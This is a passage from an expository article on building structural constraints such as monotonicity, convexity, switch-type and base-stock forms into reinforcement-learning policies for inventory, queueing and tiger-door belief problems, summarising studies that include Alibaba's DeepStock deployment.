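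Their general formula allows the penalty to use states from any distribution, but they chose the visited states because training already provides the derivatives there. Random stocks between 0 and 20 would expose B's jump from 0 to 4 units at a stock of 11. Liu, Han and colleagues, who developed the proofs of monotonicity for ReLU networks, penalise violations at points spread uniformly over the whole range. With many stock variables, however, few of these points fall in the region that matters in normal operation.

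The average reward barely changed. It fell by 0.12% to 0.26%, depending on λ, with a delay of seven periods, and changed by −0.10% to +0.07% at shorter delays. Maggiar and colleagues attribute part of the loss to slower learning, since they stopped all training after 1,000 passes. The new contour maps, drawn for the same products with λ at 100,000, were closer to the shape that theory requires.

The penalty improved the policies' shape with almost no loss in performance. This would be expected if the violations were mostly in rarely visited states, but correcting near-ties between actions in familiar states would also have little effect on performance. The test runs started with no stock, so they couldn't show whether the better-shaped policies earned more from unusual stock levels.

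### The grocery experiment

Maggiar and colleagues tested the policies under less familiar conditions using weekly sales from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery retailer. The data contain about 33,000 sales histories from 54 stores between 2013 and 2017. Prices and costs were again random, and deliveries took five weeks.

The networks were trained on 26 weeks of 2013. The 16 weeks before that only supplied them with past demand. The test covered 30,000 products over 162 weeks, starting in 2014. It included three Christmases and the surge in demand after an earthquake in April 2016. The training weeks contained no Christmas, and the networks received no information about the date.

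The researchers drew 200 random training sets of each of five sizes. On each set, they trained one network without a penalty and one with λ set to 1,000,000. The table shows the median reward per period in the test.

| Products in training | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 2,119.28 | 2,180.35 | 2,198.36 | 2,229.50 | 2,240.17 |
| With penalty | 2,133.85 | 2,183.64 | 2,199.62 | 2,229.74 | 2,240.19 |
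| Gain from penalty | 0.69% | 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The penalty therefore made little difference to a typical policy, but the means were very different. Without the penalty, the mean reward was −4.37 billion for networks trained on 100 products, about −735,000 for 1,000 products and 2,232 for 10,000 products.

These means don't show how many policies failed, because a single policy with a reward of −147 million would be enough to pull the mean of 200 policies down to −735,000. But a histogram for 1,000 products shows that poor results were more common without the penalty. The exact means for the penalised policies are uncertain because the printed values match the unpenalised medians to the cent, probably through a copying error. Maggiar and colleagues nevertheless report that the penalised policies were much more robust, even with very small training sets.

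They also traced one failure in detail, in a policy trained on 1,000 products without the penalty. It held more stock than the penalised policy from the beginning, and after the earthquake its orders and stock kept increasing together. For one product, the two policies placed very similar orders when stock was between 0 and 300, the usual range. Above 300, the unpenalised policy ordered erratically and kept buying when it already had far too much. This is the same failure as policy B's, but in a realistic simulation. The penalised policy did not fail this way, so in this case the structure seems to have generalised beyond the usual range.

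The results don't fully separate narrow coverage from overfitting. All the training products came from the same 26 weeks, and increasing their number from 100 to 10,000 removed nearly all the damage. This suggests overfitting, which more data from the same source should fix. But a larger set also contains more products with unusually high sales or stocks, so it widens coverage. Training without the penalty on 100 products with a much wider range of opening stocks would help distinguish the two.

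### Penalising states that training never visits

In *Convex Is Back*, Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025) applied a penalty across the whole state space, including states absent from training. They studied problems in which the agent can't observe the true state and has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

In the simplest problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for opening the other. Listening has a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly with a fixed probability. Let b be the probability that the tiger is behind a particular door. In a game with one move, opening that door is better than listening if 10 − 110b > −1, or b < 0.1. In longer games, the agent should likewise listen until it is sure enough where the tiger is.

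In theory, the optimal value is a convex function of the belief b. If the agent fixes a plan for what to do after each sound it might hear, the plan's expected return is a straight line in b. The optimal value at each b is the highest of these lines across all plans, so its slope never falls as b increases.

The most informative experiment trained agents with perfect listening. An agent begins with a belief of 50% and is certain after listening once, so training includes no beliefs between these two values. The point where the agent should switch from listening to opening a door lies in that gap. The researchers ran training 200 times with each method and compared the agents that had learned the optimal policy for the training version.

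These agents all earned the same in training. When tested with listening that was only 60%, 80% or 90% reliable, the ordinary agents did noticeably worse as a group than the agents trained with a convexity constraint, although the best agents of each kind did equally well. When the researchers trained agents with imperfect listening, which produces intermediate beliefs, the methods no longer differed noticeably. So the constraint helped only when training had left out the relevant states, which is stronger evidence of narrow coverage than the grocery experiment provides.

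The reason the constraint helped is less clear. The network adds one value estimate for the belief to a separate advantage estimate for each action, and the constraint applies only to the value estimate. Adding the same number for every action doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. The constraint must therefore have affected the agent's choices indirectly, for example through the layers the two parts share. Koutas and colleagues plotted the value functions of six ordinary agents and found that most were not convex, but they didn't test whether agents with larger violations of convexity played worse.

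In a larger problem, where a robot examines rocks from a distance, the penalties also raised reward under the training conditions, so they seem to have helped the agents both learn the original task and extrapolate from it.

### Switch-type networks

A designer can also choose a network that satisfies the structure whatever its weights are. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2025) did this for queues in *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems*. One small network scores each queue using only that queue's own state, such as its length and the number of jobs the server could take from it now. The server is more likely to choose queues with higher scores.

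The small network uses eʷ as each weight, where w is a stored number, so every weight is positive. When a queue grows, its score therefore never falls. The other queues' scores stay the same, so the probability of choosing the longer queue can't fall.

With ordinary ReLU units, positive weights would allow only convex functions, so a score could never rise quickly at first and then more slowly. The researchers therefore used units whose output stops rising at an upper limit. With at least four hidden layers, networks of such units can approximate any monotone function. However, the limit also makes the scores of very long queues level off. A queue of 10,000 might then score no higher than one of 1,000, and the resulting policy would satisfy the switch-type rule but might not be good.

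Wigmore and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary network on two problems. In the scheduling problem, one server chooses among four queues at each step. In the routing problem, a controller sends each arriving packet to one of eight servers. They divided each policy's cost by the cost of a standard rule, which was MaxWeight for scheduling and joining the shortest queue for routing. A ratio below 1 means the policy did better than the standard rule.

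They first used PPO to train a separate network in each of five environments per problem. Both designs reached nearly the same final cost, but the switch-type network needed fewer steps. In the routing problem, it already performed well with its initial random weights and improved only slightly in training, so most of its performance came from its design.

The researchers then trained one network on five environments at once and tested it on 95 others with different service rates and, for scheduling, different arrival rates. Both designs received these rates as inputs. The table gives the average normalised costs.

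| Problem | Environments | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, failures removed | Switch-type network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 5 in training | 6.90 | 0.91 (1 removed) | 0.86 |
| Scheduling | 95 new | 33.7 | 1.20 (19 removed) | 0.87 |
| Routing | 5 in training | 0.57 | None removed | 0.55 |
| Routing | 95 new | 1.03 | 0.94 (1 removed) | 0.63 |

A failure here is a normalised cost above 5. The ordinary network failed in one of its five training environments, so poor generalisation doesn't explain the whole difference in scheduling. But the switch-type network's advantage was much larger in the new environments, even with the failures excluded.

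The experiment is only indirect evidence about structure in unvisited states, because it changed the rates but not the starting queue lengths, and Wigmore and colleagues didn't count the ordinary network's violations. But a policy that handles unfamiliar rates badly lets its queues grow, and may then have to act on queues longer than any in training.

The designs also differ in how they score queues. The switch-type network scores every queue with the same small network, so five scheduling environments give it 20 examples of a queue with its own rates. The ordinary network is trained on only five combinations of eight rates. A network with shared scoring but unrestricted weights would show how much of the gain comes from monotonicity, but the study doesn't include one.

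*CC-AOS* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison. It studies when to stop a process in which continuing carries a penalty, using two networks with the same number of parameters and the same training. They differ only in the part that estimates the value of continuing, which in one network is restricted to the shape that theory requires. The unrestricted network violated monotonicity in 7.10% of checks and the restricted one in none. The unrestricted network still did about 0.5% better on the task itself, so fairly common violations can have little effect on the objective.

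### Learning the threshold itself

When there are only two actions, a network can learn the threshold between them. *DeepTOP* (Nakhleh and Hou, 2022) uses the example of a station that charges electric cars while the price of electricity varies. The network takes as input how much charge a car still needs and how soon it will leave, but not the current price. It outputs the highest price worth paying, and the station charges the car only if the current price is lower. The decision can therefore change only once as the price rises, whatever the network's weights are.

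Imposing a threshold also simplifies training. If the threshold is 30 cents, raising it to 31 changes the decision only for prices between 30 and 31. Nakhleh and Hou prove that the gradient depends on the difference between the values of charging and waiting at the threshold, weighted by how often that state occurs. The network doesn't have to learn a separate decision at 80 cents, because the threshold determines it.

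In simulations of car charging, stock ordering and production, DeepTOP learned faster than two general-purpose algorithms, DDPG and TD3. In the charging problem, it nearly matched the known optimal rule after about 2,000 steps. These results show that the threshold form makes learning easier, but the simulations include no test outside the training conditions. The guarantee also covers only one variable, so the threshold price could still move the wrong way as a car's departure approaches.

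### Ordering up to a learned level

Maggiar and colleagues suggest a similar design for inventory problems with instant delivery. The network is not given the current stock and outputs the level to order up to, so every such policy has the base-stock shape at every stock level. They report that this design improved performance, but they consider it fragile because small changes to the problem can make the base-stock rule wrong.

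Xie, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepStock*, use a looser version for the Chinese online retailer Alibaba:

order = max(target − total stock, 0),

where total stock includes outstanding orders. The network that sets the target still sees the stock, so it can depart from the base-stock rule where that pays. It can also break monotonicity. If the target is 100 at a total stock of 120 and 330 at a total stock of 300, the shop orders nothing in the first case and 30 units in the second. The formula makes the correct shape easy to learn, because a target that hardly reacts to stock is enough, but it doesn't guarantee that shape.

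The researchers tested this form on simulated products whose customers wait. In the test with the least data, they trained on five demand histories and used five more as a validation set to choose the settings and the final policy. The table shows the cost relative to a near-optimal benchmark for three training methods. DDPG learns a Q-function and adjusts the policy to raise the Q-function's estimates. The last method takes gradients through a simulator, as DirectBackprop does.

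| Method | Validation demand: ordinary form | Validation demand: base-stock form | New demand: ordinary form | New demand: base-stock form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −2.18% | +1.74% | +15.05% | +8.27% |
| PPO | +2.97% | +8.36% | +16.75% | +10.86% |
| Simulator gradients | −5.23% | −3.05% | +9.54% | +9.73% |

With DDPG and PPO, the base-stock form did worse on the demand used to choose the policy but better on new demand, which suggests less overfitting. Unusual opening stocks can't explain this, because every run started with no stock. Imposed structure can therefore also help in states like those seen in training, by giving the network fewer ways to fit noise. Across three such tests with three methods each, the base-stock form lowered the cost on new demand in eight of nine cases. The exception was the last row of the table.

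Xie and colleagues give another reason for the gain with DDPG, which has to estimate the value of the best action in each state. They say this value is easier to learn when the action is a target rather than an order, because the best order changes with the stock while the best target stays the same.

### Deployment at Alibaba

The researchers also tested the methods on Alibaba's recorded demand from February to April 2025. With DDPG, the base-stock form reduced the share of days a product was out of stock by about four percentage points. Adding a second constraint, which ties orders to past and forecast demand, brought the reduction to ten points and shortened the average time in stock by six days. With simulator gradients, the base-stock form left the share of days out of stock almost unchanged and shortened the time in stock by about a day and a half.

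Alibaba first tried DDPG with these constraints in July 2024, on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, these products spent 9.53 fewer days in stock and ran out slightly less often. But Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems, some of which might have improved anyway. For a much larger rollout in April 2025, it compared the new policy with a simulation of its previous system over the same month. The new policy shortened the time in stock by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no clear change in how often products ran out. By October 2025, Alibaba was using the method for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

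These results are strong evidence that a network with a classical rule built in can work on a large scale, but weak evidence about structure in unfamiliar states. The live tests compared the network with Alibaba's earlier systems, not with an unconstrained version of itself. Xie and colleagues report how often products ran out and how long they stayed in stock, but not how orders varied with stock. Alibaba also aims to retrain the policy every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so the policy may rarely face conditions far from those in training.

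### Lost flexibility and harder training

Maggiar and colleagues prefer penalties to monotone networks, which they consider either too limited or hard to train. They also note that monotonicity is only one of the Morton–Zipkin bounds. A monotone network could still violate the others by cutting its order more for an extra unit on the shelf than for one ordered yesterday, or by cutting it by two units for each extra unit of stock.

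Changing the network's inputs can fix the first of these problems. If the inputs are the running totals used to derive the bounds, and the network's order never rises as any of them increases, then yesterday's order always affects today's at least as much as units on the shelf do. The limit of one unit would still need a separate constraint.

Building the structure into the network made training less reliable in one study and faster in another. Koutas and colleagues also tried a network that guarantees convexity by having no negative weights after the first layer. With perfect listening, only 68 of its 200 runs learned the optimal policy, compared with 193 for the ordinary network and 183 for the most successful penalty. The researchers suspect that correcting the weights after each training step interfered with learning. The switch-type network needs no such corrections because it uses eʷ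 as the weight, which is positive for every w, and it learned faster than an ordinary network. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison only suggests that the method of keeping weights positive affects training.

A network can also be made monotone without requiring positive weights. If its slope always lies between −1 and 1, adding the input to its output gives a function that never falls. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) compares its own monotone network with several other designs, including networks with bounded slopes.

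Switch-type networks exclude non-monotone rules, and they also exclude any rule in which the choice between two queues depends on the length of a third, because each queue's score depends only on its own state. Wigmore and colleagues take the equal costs in single environments as a sign that the optimal policies are switch-type. But two designs can reach the same cost without either being optimal, and the researchers leave a proof to future work.

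### When the imposed structure is wrong

Structure that is optimal for one problem can be expensive in another. Suppose each delivery to the small shop costs $10. A base-stock rule orders after every day with any demand, or three days in four, and the best such rule costs about $10.13 a day in the long run. Restoring stock to 8 units whenever it falls below 3 costs about $6.45 a day. This policy orders 6 units at a stock of 2 and none at a stock of 3, so it violates the bound that one extra unit in stock should cut the order by at most one.

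A network that can only follow a base-stock rule could not learn the cheaper policy, and a large penalty for violating the one-unit bound would push training away from it. A network could still learn that policy if the only requirement were that it never order more when stock is higher. Imposing a weak property that holds in many versions of a problem is therefore safer than imposing a complete rule that holds in one.

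The base-stock rule is also too rigid for lost sales with delivery delays. *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to relax it. A policy can count some outstanding orders less than others, close only part of the gap between stock and target, or let the target vary with the state. An imperfect rule can also guide training. In *Reward shaping to improve the performance of deep reinforcement learning*, De Moor, Gijsbrechts and Boute used existing rules of thumb to shape the reward for networks that manage perishable goods.

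Training can sometimes show that a structure is wrong. If raising λ substantially lowers the ordinary reward, the structure probably conflicts with the problem. In the Amazon simulations the reward barely changed, as expected for bounds that theory supports. This check works only if the simulator includes whatever makes the structure wrong, such as the $10 delivery charge.

For some inputs, theory doesn't establish whether a higher value should raise or lower a queue's score. Wigmore and colleagues chose the direction for the average service rate by trying different signs. In the scheduling problem, the network did best when a higher average rate lowered the score, probably because it also receives the number of jobs the server could take from each queue at that moment. If the server could take 3 jobs from either of two queues, and their average rates are 1 and 2.5, the first queue offers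 the rarer opportunity. With the opposite sign, the network could not have learned this preference.
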